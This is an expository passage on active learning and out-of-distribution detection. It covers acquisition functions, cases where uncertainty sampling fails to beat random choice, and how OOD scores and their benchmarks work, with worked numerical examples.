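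Researchers usually simulate the oracle by hiding the labels of an already labeled data set and revealing each one when the acquisition function selects its input. In *BoSS*, Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and added 1,000 more in each of 20 cycles, for a total of 21,000 labels. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, they started with ten labels and finished with 210. To see whether the acquisition function helps, researchers run the same cycles with randomly chosen inputs and compare the accuracy at each budget.

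### The main acquisition functions

The simplest functions need only one model's probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely class and p₂ that of the second. *Least confidence* picks the input with the highest value of

1 − p₁

and *margin* picks the one with the lowest value of

p₁ − p₂

A third rule picks the input with the highest entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all classes. With two classes, the three rules rank inputs in the same order. With three classes, they can each pick a different input:

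| Input | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 0.74 |
| B | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| C | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.04** |

Margin picks A, where two classes have nearly equal probability and the third has almost none. Entropy picks C, where the remaining probability is spread evenly. All three rules would rank a confident error such as the white dog near the bottom of the pool.

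With several models, any measure of their disagreement can serve as the acquisition function. One such measure, BALD, estimates how much information a label would provide about the model's parameters.

Some parameters have no effect on the predictions that the developers care about. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* therefore introduced the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, which measures how much a label should reveal about the labels of other inputs. The developers supply a sample of *target inputs*, such as those the model meets in use. If y is the label of the candidate x, and y* is the label of a target input x*, then

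EPIG(x) = average over x* of [H(y) + H(y*) − H(y, y*)]

The last term is the entropy of the two labels taken together. The bracket is zero if the two labels are independent under the ensemble's predictions.

Suppose an ensemble has four members, all completely sure of their predictions, and there is one target input:

| Member | Candidate A | Candidate B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | dog | dog |
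| 2 | dog | cat | dog |
| 3 | cat | dog | cat |
| 4 | cat | cat | cat |

The members split evenly on both candidates, so BALD scores each at 0.693 nats. Labeling either candidate would rule out two of the four members. The remaining two would agree on the target if A were labeled but disagree if B were, so EPIG is 0.693 for A and 0 for B. EPIG would be 0 for both if all four members called the target a cat, even if they were wrong.

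Young derives a formula for the value of a label. In the problem with two regions, this value is the information the label gives about the hidden bit J, minus the information it would still give about J if the target's label were already known. The formula subtracts the second amount because it does not help predict the target. If the pool contains only inputs from region 0, whose labels are unrelated to J, no acquisition function can help. Likewise, active learning cannot select white dogs for labeling if the pool contains none.

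*Coverage* methods, of which core-set selection is the best known, do not use the model's predictions. A simple version picks the unlabelled input that is farthest from its nearest labelled one. On a line from 0 to 1,000 with labels at both ends, it picks 500, then 250 and 750. The model's confidence cannot distort the choice, but the distances usually come from features that a neural network has computed. If those features recorded only colour, a white dog would lie right next to the white cats, and the rule would be unlikely to pick it.

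### Why batches need diversity

Developers ask for many labels at once, partly because retraining a large network can take hours or days, and Huseljic and colleagues note that a single additional label hardly changes the network's predictions. Another reason is that annotators won't wait long for the next question. Gonsior and colleagues allowed five minutes of computation per cycle, assuming that an annotator would wait about as long as a coffee break.

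The most uncertain inputs are often nearly identical, so labeling one can make labels for the others redundant. Suppose that points numbered 0 to 999 lie on a line, with label 0 below a single boundary and label 1 above it. The boundary is at 300, but the learner has labels only for the two end points, which leaves 999 possible positions for the boundary. It can request ten more labels.

| How the learner picks ten points | Possible positions left |
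|---|---|
| The ten most uncertain points (495 to 504), all at once | 495 |
| Ten evenly spaced points, all at once | about 90 |
| The most uncertain point, ten times in a row | 1 |

Each point from 495 to 504 is an excellent query by itself, but they all have label 1, and after the first few the rest add almost nothing. When we choose a batch, we can't use the label of one point to choose the next, as we can with single queries, so we have to spread the points out in advance.

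Most batch methods diversify the batch by sorting the inputs into clusters and taking an informative one from each. BADGE, a common choice, selects inputs that would change the model strongly and in different directions. Testing every possible batch to find the best one is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten inputs from 1,000. Huseljic and colleagues expect diversity to help most in early cycles, and suggest that later batches may do better with less varied inputs that the model is more uncertain about.

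Randomness is another way to spread the queries. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM on a Budget*, point out that uncertainty sampling can repeatedly select inputs from one noisy part of the decision boundary and miss informative inputs elsewhere. Their method draws inputs from the pool at random and accepts each with a probability that depends on the model's uncertainty about it, so even inputs with fairly low uncertainty have a small chance of being labeled.

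### Fifty errors on a line

A learner can find the boundary exactly and still have a blind spot. Suppose the 1,000 points now have label 0 below 500 and 1 from 500 upwards, except that the 50 points from 800 to 849 also have label 0. The learner can use only single-threshold rules, which predict 0 below the threshold and 1 from there upwards. Its committee consists of every threshold that fits the labels so far, and the learner queries the point on which the committee is most evenly split.

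It first queries 500 and gets label 1. It then queries 250, 375, 438, 469, 485, 493, 497 and 499, and gets label 0 each time. After these nine queries, only the threshold at 500 is left. The committee agrees on every point, so vote entropy, BALD and EPIG are zero across the pool, but the model is wrong on all 50 points from 800 to 849.

The first label, a 1 at point 500, was enough to hide the errors at higher points. It ruled out every threshold above 500, so every committee member then predicted 1 for all the higher points. The other eight queries refined the boundary, the only place where the members still disagreed. No member could predict that the labels change back to 0, because a rule with a single threshold allows only one change. An acquisition function that uses only the model's predictions cannot find errors that the model's assumptions rule out.

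Least-confidence sampling would eventually reach 800 if the model gave graded probabilities. If confidence rose with distance from the boundary at 500, the sampling would work outwards in both directions and label about 600 points before reaching 800.

Methods that ignore the model's predictions are much faster here. The 50 points make up 5% of the pool, so just under 60 random labels have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Twenty labels spaced 50 points apart are certain to include one. But the same spacing takes many more labels when the inputs have more dimensions, with 400 needed for a square and 8,000 for a cube.

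Finding one of the errors would not be enough to correct them, because the best single threshold is still 500. The developer would have to give the learner a richer set of rules. Labelling one of the errors can even make the learner less accurate. If the starting set had contained point 825, with its label 0, this learner would have ruled out every threshold up to 825 and chosen 850. It would then be wrong on the 300 points from 500 to 799.

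A standard test would still count the nine queries as a success, because the model is right on 95% of the points. If the nine labels were instead chosen at random and none fell between 800 and 849, a threshold halfway between the nearest 0 and the nearest 1 would miss the boundary by about 50 points on average, and accuracy would be about 90%. Active learning is more accurate, but its remaining errors are all confident. Checking the final model against its nine labels would not reveal these errors either, since it gets all nine right.

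Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) described a similar problem in classifying real documents, which they called the *missed cluster effect*. A class may contain several clusters of documents, such as separate topics, and the initial labeled set may have no documents from one of them. If the model confidently assigns that cluster to the wrong class, an uncertainty-based learner is unlikely to select its documents for labeling. They also warned that because the labeled documents are a biased sample, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned a class at all.

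### Inputs that the model cannot learn

The opposite problem occurs when the model is rightly unsure, but a label doesn't help. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. With five models and four data sets, they tested eight selection methods, including random choice, least confidence, entropy, BALD and three versions of core-set selection.

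On the whole, none of the selection methods beat random choice, and some did worse. This held for collections with 400,000 and 900,000 questions and for two small ones with only 20 possible answers, so a large number of possible answers was not the cause. The size of the starting set also made little difference. On the largest collection of human-written questions, a model that already had half the labels gained only two percentage points of accuracy from the other half.

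To find the reason, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the entire pool and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout. They examined 100 of these questions, and all fell into a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car. Others required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, or were ambiguous. The researchers call such groups *collective outliers*, because the questions resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data.

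The acquisition functions tended to select these questions. The models' predictions on them had low confidence, so least confidence and entropy ranked them highly. BALD also kept choosing them. Core-set selection did too, because they looked different from the questions already labeled. Random selection picked them only in proportion to their share of the pool, so it collected more questions that the models could learn from.

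Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn. After that, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter or a tenth of the pool. This is strong evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but removing them isn't a remedy, because identifying them this way requires labels for the whole pool.

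The models in this test are old, and current ones can read text in pictures, so the same questions might no longer be outliers. But any model has some inputs it can't learn, and uncertainty alone does not separate these from the ones it can. Labeling the inputs it can't learn is still useful for finding errors, because it reveals a kind of question that the model gets wrong, even though retraining on the answers doesn't fix the errors.

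### Unfamiliar materials

Uncertainty can also be a poor guide when the whole pool is unfamiliar. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of materials from data without fluorine compounds. For formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements, the average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar materials and 1.091, about 30 times as large, on fluorine compounds. When they left out iron compounds instead, the error rose only from 0.037 to 0.064.

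They then added the missing compounds to the training data step by step, choosing them either at random or by highest uncertainty. For fluorine, random choice did at least as well as every uncertainty measure until the training data included a fifth of the available compounds. When they predicted the band gap, which affects how well a material conducts electricity, no uncertainty measure beat random choice. For iron, ensemble disagreement did slightly better in some tests, but the difference was within the variation between repeated runs.

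Dale and colleagues also recalibrated the uncertainties on familiar materials, but this generally did not help. One of their two methods multiplied all uncertainties by a common factor, which leaves the order of the queries almost unchanged. The other could change the order and sometimes made the selection worse. They conclude that the variance of an ensemble's predictions may not capture what the model is missing. A random sample also has an advantage when everything in the pool is new, because it covers the full variety of what the model has to learn.

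### When active learning beats random choice

Earlier comparisons contradict each other. Gonsior and colleagues describe one in which random choice beat most strategies in 89% of the experiments, and another in which more than half of the strategies did not significantly outperform it. Three surveys found uncertainty-based strategies best, but each recommended a different one.

To explain this, they ran the largest comparison so far, with 4.6 million combinations of 92 data sets, 28 implementations of selection strategies, six batch sizes, three kinds of model and 100 starting points for each data set. They then checked whether small random subsets of these combinations ranked the strategies in the same order as the full set. The rankings varied widely with fewer than about 2,000 combinations and became reliable only at around 4,000. Five of the 17 earlier studies they list had fewer than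 2,000, so some of the contradictions are probably due to chance.

The results also depended on how a strategy was implemented. Two implementations of one strategy, QUIRE, gave results with a correlation of only 0.45, and even two implementations of random selection reached only 0.79. A single comparison on one data set is therefore weak evidence that one strategy is better than another.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, calls random sampling the most important baseline and a study without it critically flawed. It lists three conditions under which active learning can lose its advantage: very few starting labels, large batches and distribution shift. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the baseline should be strong. Developers can get more from a randomly chosen training set by adding altered copies of its images or by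 also learning from unlabelled data, so studies should test whether active learning still helps when these methods are already in use.

Huseljic and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on when selection does help. They compared strategies on ten image collections with two pretrained networks, training only the final layer and repeating each experiment ten times. They also built a selector, BoSS, to show what good selection could achieve. In each cycle, BoSS takes 100 candidate batches from ten strategies, trains the final layer on each batch with its true labels, and keeps the batch that gives the highest test accuracy. Nobody could use BoSS in practice because it needs the true labels in advance.

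BoSS beat random selection by up to about 20 percentage points on two of the smaller datasets. On ImageNet, with one of the networks, the best practical strategy improved on random selection by about half as much as BoSS did. The gap between practical strategies and BoSS was smallest on the simpler datasets and largest on those with many classes. Practical strategies can't close this gap entirely, because some of BoSS's advantage comes from knowing the labels.

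BoSS kept batches from different strategies at different stages. At the start, it mostly kept batches of representative inputs, which came from clusters made using the true labels. Towards the end, as accuracy levelled off, it kept random batches more often. Because no strategy was best throughout, a developer who chooses one in advance can't count on the best result, and Huseljic and colleagues suggest combining several.

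Other recent studies also find gains mainly at small and medium budgets. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), which proposes a new strategy, reports that on images the better strategies had a modest lead early on. The differences shrank as the number of labels grew, as expected, since every strategy ends up with the same training set once the pool is empty. On one tabular dataset, however, random choice trailed most of the other strategies even at large budgets.

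Active learning also works when a large language model supplies the labels. Luccioli and colleagues trained small text classifiers on such labels and report that, in the best case, their method needed 80% fewer labels than random selection. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), a large model wrote training examples for a smaller one. Random selection needed 1.3 to 2 times as many examples to match the best active method. Simple uncertainty sampling did about as well as, or better than, having a language model score the examples, but two methods that aim for diverse data hardly beat random selection. For queries about human preferences, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active learning in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

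Whether active learning beats random choice can depend on how the study measures error. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) used active learning to help design the channel that guides a car's window glass. The table compares the most efficient active learning result with the best result from random choice using up to 100,000 labels, and with a model trained on all the data. R² is the share of the variation that the model explains.

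| Training data | R² | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 76,000 chosen labels | 0.984 | 0.0164 | 0.0628 |
| 60,000 random labels | 0.974 | 0.0260 | 0.0503 |
| All 886,215 labels | 0.976 | 0.0243 | 0.0598 |

Active learning had the lowest squared error but the highest absolute error. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so the chosen labels evidently prevented some large errors but led to more small ones. That is worthwhile if the developers mainly fear large errors. The two methods were about equally good for developers who only needed an R² of 0.90.

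These studies measure average performance, which reveals little about blind spots. If a model is wrong on a group that makes up 1% of the inputs, correcting the whole group raises accuracy by only one percentage point. A strategy can therefore beat random choice in every test above and still never select an input from that group. There is a good case for spending part of the budget on labeling randomly chosen inputs, even when active learning gives the more accurate model.

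### Uncertainty that language models state themselves

A language model can learn from labelled examples in its prompt without retraining, and it can output an uncertainty for each prediction. The cycle could then be very simple, with the developer asking for the uncertainties, measuring the most uncertain cases and adding the results to the prompt. This would work only if the model's reported uncertainty tended to be higher where its error was larger.

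*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested how well stated uncertainty tracks actual error in seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model received between 30 and about 1,000 molecules with a measured property, then predicted the property for 150 others and gave a standard deviation for each prediction. On three data sets that the models did not appear to have memorised, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and at most 0.46. The correlations for conventional statistical models were about the same.

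A correlation of 0.3 is weak but still of some use. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the 20% of molecules with the highest uncertainty would include about a third of the 20% with the largest errors. A random 20% would include only a fifth of them. The other two thirds or so of the largest errors would be among molecules about which the model was more certain.

The language models' main advantage was accuracy with few examples. With 30 molecules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a lower error than every conventional model on every data set. Its typical error in predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water was 0.60, about half the 1.17 of TabPFN, a strong model for tables of data. Busch and colleagues therefore think the strongest language models are probably the better basis for active learning with up to about 120 labels. But they ran no active-learning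 loop, so it is still unknown whether the chosen molecules would improve the predictions faster than random ones. The materials study is a reason for caution, because when researchers ran the loop there, choosing inputs by uncertainty often failed to beat choosing them at random.

Most of the models had partly memorised the fourth data set, on solubility in water, and the rank correlation on it rose to between about 0.4 and 0.6. The models stated less uncertainty for values they could recall, and they also predicted those values more accurately. A test on well-known data can therefore make stated uncertainty look like a better guide than it would be for molecules nobody has measured.

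## How out-of-distribution scores are computed

Dale and colleagues knew which elements their training data lacked, but developers usually don't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs a deployed model will receive. OOD scores are meant to identify those inputs. Developers can add a score to a classifier already in use, because computing it doesn't require labels for the new inputs and usually takes only one model. The classifier may still be right about an input that the score flags.

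### New classes and changed conditions

Some OOD inputs belong to a *new class* that was absent from the training data, such as a horse shown to the classifier of cats and dogs. Others show a familiar class under *changed conditions*, such as a dog photographed with a thermal camera. The white dog is a mild case of changed conditions, because only its colour is new for dogs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives different scanners and unfamiliar instruments as examples from medical imaging. The standard image benchmarks mostly test new classes.

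Researchers also distinguish *near* from *far* OOD inputs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives an unseen dog breed as a near case for a model trained on other breeds, and vehicles as a far case for a model trained on animals. For small photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, benchmarks classify data sets as near or far by their content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so the ImageNet benchmark counts a data set as near if detection proved hard, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Near OOD inputs on ImageNet are therefore harder to detect partly by definition.

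### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest scores use only the logits. The *maximum softmax probability* is the confidence itself, and the lower it is, the more suspect the input. The *energy* score is

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

and a higher energy makes an input more suspect. Two inputs show the difference:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
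| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5.02 | −5.02 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 0.976 | 2.02 | −2.02 |

The logits in the second row are those in the first row minus 3. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence is the same in both rows. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits. If familiar inputs usually have a log-sum-exp of about 5, the second input may be out-of-distribution.

Energy is closely related to the largest logit, since

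log-sum-exp = largest logit − log(confidence)

In the first row, the largest logit is 5 and the correction is 0.025. When confidence is near 1, the correction is close to 0, so energy is almost equal to the largest logit with its sign reversed. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, the AUROCs of the two scores differed by no more than about 0.003 on any of the four benchmarks.

Energy scores are not always better than confidence scores. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested both on three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC for distinguishing in-distribution images from images in five far-OOD datasets.

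| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older convolutional network | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B, a vision transformer | 0.82 | 0.62 |

*TriScore* (2026) also reports lower values for energy than for confidence on all five of its OOD sets. Hassan and colleagues attribute many detectors' weak results on newer networks to those networks' normalisation layers and activation functions. But Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are alike in both respects, so something else must explain why energy works on one and fails on the other.

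### Scores from internal features

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, its *feature vector*, just before it computes the logits. In ResNet-50, this vector has 2,048 numbers. To build a feature-based score, developers run the training data through the network once and record where the vectors lie. The score then measures how far a new input's vector is from them.

The *Mahalanobis distance* summarises the training vectors by a mean μ꜀ for each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. For a feature vector φ, the distance to class c is

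d꜀ = (φ − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ꜀)

and the OOD score is the smallest distance to any class. If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that feature's variance. A deviation therefore counts for more where the training data vary little.

The *residual* measures how much of a new vector lies outside the directions in which the training vectors vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions. The score is the squared length of what remains after subtracting the part of the vector that lies along them.

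Suppose one class has a mean of zero, and its training vectors have a variance of 4 in the first feature, 0.25 in the second and almost none in the third. The first two features are then the main directions.

| Input | Features | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance in the main directions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
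| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A is farthest from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is only two standard deviations out, while B is four. C is the closest, and only the residual shows that it differs from the training data in a way that they hardly ever vary. (In Young's linear model, the variance of an ensemble's predictions was proportional to a squared residual of this kind, so there the two signals rank inputs in the same order.)

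Krumpl and colleagues multiply the two scores. This emphasises inputs that are unusual in both respects, but the product is zero for all three inputs in the table. Real features will rarely give an exact zero, but a small score can still make the product small when the other score is large.

The *k-nearest-neighbour* score is the distance from a new vector to the k-th nearest training vector, so computing it requires keeping the training vectors. Taking k larger than 1 prevents a single odd training example from making a strange input look normal. The score requires no assumption about the shape of the data. Suppose a class forms two tight clusters, at −5 and +5 on one feature, and a new input lies at 0. Its Mahalanobis distance is zero because it is at the class mean, but its nearest neighbours are about 5 away.

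The drawback is that the developers must store the reference vectors and search them for every input. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that divides each class into clusters, records the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster, and counts how many features of a new input fall outside those ranges.

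All these scores depend on which features the developers use. Many networks compute each final feature as an average over positions in the image. If there are 49 positions, a strong response of 4.9 in one place and zero elsewhere gives the same average, 0.1, as a faint response of 0.1 everywhere. Hassan and colleagues added a multiple of the standard deviation across positions to the average, which separates these cases. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the nearest-neighbour score on Swin-B accepted 69% of far OOD images before this change and 37% after it.

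The best layer also varies. Krumpl and colleagues fitted weights for combining the scores of several layers, and the weights depended on the OOD data used for fitting. Early layers got most of the weight for one set of medical images, and deep layers got most of it for ImageNet.

### Likelihood under a model of the data

A *generative model* learns the probability distribution of the training inputs. It assigns each input a likelihood, and a low likelihood should mean that the input is out-of-distribution. But Hassan and colleagues point out that earlier work found deep generative models can assign high likelihoods to out-of-distribution images with a simple structure.

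A simplified model shows how a foreign image can even be rated as more likely than the training images. Suppose each image has 1,000 pixels, which vary independently around known means with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood of an image is then

constant − ½ × (sum of squared deviations from the means)

For a typical training image, the sum is about 1,000, so the second term is −500. For plainer out-of-distribution images whose pixels vary half as much, the sum is about 250 and the term is −125. The model therefore gives each of these images a log-likelihood 375 nats higher than a typical training image's. An image with every pixel at its mean has the highest likelihood, although no training image looks like it.

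The model is not wrong here, because the likelihood of one particular image differs from the chance of getting an image of that general kind. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but practically every real sequence has about 400 tails. In this simple case, flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would solve the problem.

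### Thresholds and false alarms

To turn a score into a detector, developers choose a threshold. By convention, they set it to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, which requires no OOD data. Researchers then report the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, usually called FPR95.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector accepts 30% of those:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
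| In-distribution | 495 | 9,405 |
| OOD | 70 | 30 |

Only 70 of the 565 alarms, about one in eight, are real. Catching all 100 OOD inputs would raise this only to about one in six, because the same threshold would still produce 495 false alarms. Accepting 99% of normal inputs instead would reduce false alarms to 99, but the detector would miss more OOD inputs.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would raise 700 real alarms and 450 false ones, so about 61% would be real. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 changes with how common OOD inputs are, so a developer cannot tell from a good benchmark result how many alarms will be real.

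### Results on current benchmarks

Yahiaoui and colleagues list results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with near and far OOD images separated:

| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Near OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 0.85 | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 | 85% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 | 71% |
| ViM (residual combined with logits) | 0.72 | 0.93 | 71% |
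| SCALE | 0.81 | 0.97 | 60% |

SCALE adjusts the strength of the network's features before computing an energy score. The feature-based scores in the table did worse than plain confidence on near OOD images, but two of the three did clearly better on far OOD images.

This ranking does not hold for other networks. On Swin-B, Hassan and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.29 for SCALE on far OOD images, which is much worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance, the weakest score in the table, reached 0.93 on far images with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Gains also differ between convolutional networks. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on SSB-hard, a near OOD set, SCALE raised the AUROC over softmax confidence by 0.053 with ResNet-50 but by only 0.016 with DenseNet-121. Krumpl and colleagues note that methods that do well on natural images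 often do much worse on medical and industrial ones. Developers should test a score on their own network and kind of data before relying on it.

Stronger networks have made the older benchmarks much easier. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a large classifier with 91.5% accuracy. The best detector wrongly accepted only 16.9% of the images in NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD set, but the best one on the paper's own new set wrongly accepted 65.0%.

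Rozumnyi and colleagues built the new set from ImageNet's labelling errors. Earlier annotators could not assign 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images to any ImageNet class. The team re-examined these and kept 655 that clearly show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These images had already misled the people who checked ImageNet, so the 65.0% is a result for unusually deceptive images rather than an estimate for everyday use.

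Models trained on images with matching text can measure how similar an image is to any written name, including names outside the known classes. A detector can therefore score an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the known classes. Across eight such models, the best ordinary scores accepted an average of 77.8% of the new images as known. This fell to 58.6% when GPT supplied 20 closely related outside names for each class, and to 13.8% with the correct names of the test images. The models' features evidently contain most of the necessary information, but using it requires guessing in advance which new objects will appear.

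### Flaws in the benchmarks

Some OOD test sets contain images that are not OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that NINCO's creators found that more than half the images in some widely used sets show objects from ImageNet's classes. A detector loses points for correctly accepting such an image.

Balachandran found a different flaw in a test on scanned documents, where a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test treated memos as OOD, but the model had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them. The detector therefore correctly rated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as a failure. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC for memos was 0.911.

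When a benchmark has such a leak, a simple classifier trained with labels can separate the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, while detectors that don't use labels do badly. Balachandran looked for this pattern in 24 standard pairs of image data sets and found it only once, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set for a CIFAR-100 model. That pair contains no leak, but it is hard because the broad classes of CIFAR-10 overlap with the finer ones of CIFAR-100. Such leaks can invalidate a single benchmark, but they do not seem to affect the standard image comparisons.

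A more common problem is that developers who use OOD examples to fit a detector usually test it on other images from the same OOD set. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) instead tested fitted detectors on an OOD set that was not used in fitting. The table shows average AUROCs over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 networks.

| What was fitted | ImageNet, same OOD set | ImageNet, new OOD set | CIFAR-100, same OOD set | CIFAR-100, new OOD set |
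|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| A linear detector on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the score that used no OOD data at all. Lee and Kang explain that the detector partly learns which known classes an OOD set resembles. A detector fitted on plants, for example, can learn to flag anything that looks like a flower, which does not help with photographs of textures.

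They tested this explanation with detectors that used an input's distances to all the class means. Sorting the distances by size keeps their values but discards which class each belongs to. On ImageNet, sorting reduced the average gap between old and new OOD sets from 0.083 to 0.031. Choosing a single constant on a separate OOD set, as many papers do, caused no measurable inflation.

### Text and language models

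The same formulas apply to text classifiers, which also compute logits and features. In Balachandran's tests, Mahalanobis distance separated news articles from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.94, using a RoBERTa model trained on the reviews. Detection was much harder in a near-OOD test, where the new class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware and the model had been trained on other newsgroups. The AUROC was 0.51 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for nearest neighbours. A classifier trained with labels reached 0.88, so the features did contain a usable difference.

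*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes tests on Meta's generative LLaMA models in which Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on in-distribution text could improve OOD detection. Fine-tuning also gives developers a definite set of texts to count as in-distribution, whereas a general-purpose model has no obvious boundary because its training data may cover almost any topic.

*OODBench* (2026) faces this difficulty with models that process both images and text. It counts test data as OOD if the estimated overlap in content with a model's training data is negligible and the models do consistently worse on it. The first condition is hard to check for commercial models whose training data is secret. The second treats poor performance as evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but familiar inputs can also be difficult.

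### Sequences of actions

When an agent acts step by step, a detector has to score every step, and the agent's actions affect what it observes next. For *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each run. They compared each detector's scores with its scores at the same steps of a run without the fault.

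| Fault | AUROC of the best of eight detectors |
|---|---|
| Noise in the sensor readings | 0.999 |
| An engine command that gets stuck | 0.919 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 |
| Exaggerated motion, but only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

A score computed from one state at a time cannot detect delayed observations, because each one is a normal state that arrives late. The best detector for this fault learned to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score was the smallest error among several sampled predictions. It also had the highest average AUROC over all nine faults, 0.874, compared with 0.720 for disagreement within an ensemble of predictive models.

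However, the detector with the highest AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps out of the 334 that followed the start of a fault, counting runs without an alarm as 334. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score in fault-free validation data, and most faulty steps scored below that. A detector based on simple statistics of recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but needed only 49 steps.

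Scores that drift over time can also distort the results. One detector's scores rose during normal runs, so it separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81 even when there was no fault. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.90 when faulty steps were compared with earlier steps of the same run, but only 0.54 when they were compared with the same steps of a fault-free run.

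## Why unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions are different things

An OOD score helps find errors only to the extent that a model is wrong on unfamiliar inputs and right on familiar ones. Models also get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong, so even a perfect OOD detector would flag some correct predictions and miss some errors.

### The four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the prediction for it can be right or wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show all four combinations with CIFAR-10 photographs that they brightened in steps. Their network was right on 93.7% of the original pictures, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 55.2% at a factor of 3. A test with 10,000 original pictures and 10,000 at a factor of 3 would therefore give these counts:

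| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened pictures | 5,520 | 4,480 |

A detector that flagged every brightened picture and no others would be perfect at OOD detection. It would catch 4,480 errors, but it would also reject 5,520 correct predictions and miss the 630 errors on original pictures. A perfect detector of new classes would reject no correct predictions, because a classifier of cats and dogs can't be right about a horse, but it would still miss errors on familiar inputs.

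Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. An input the model gets wrong is *out-of-model-scope*, and out-of-model-scope detection is the task of finding such inputs without their labels. Unlike being OOD, which depends on the training data, being out-of-model-scope depends on the particular model. Two networks trained on the same pictures can have different scopes, and retraining can bring an input into scope.

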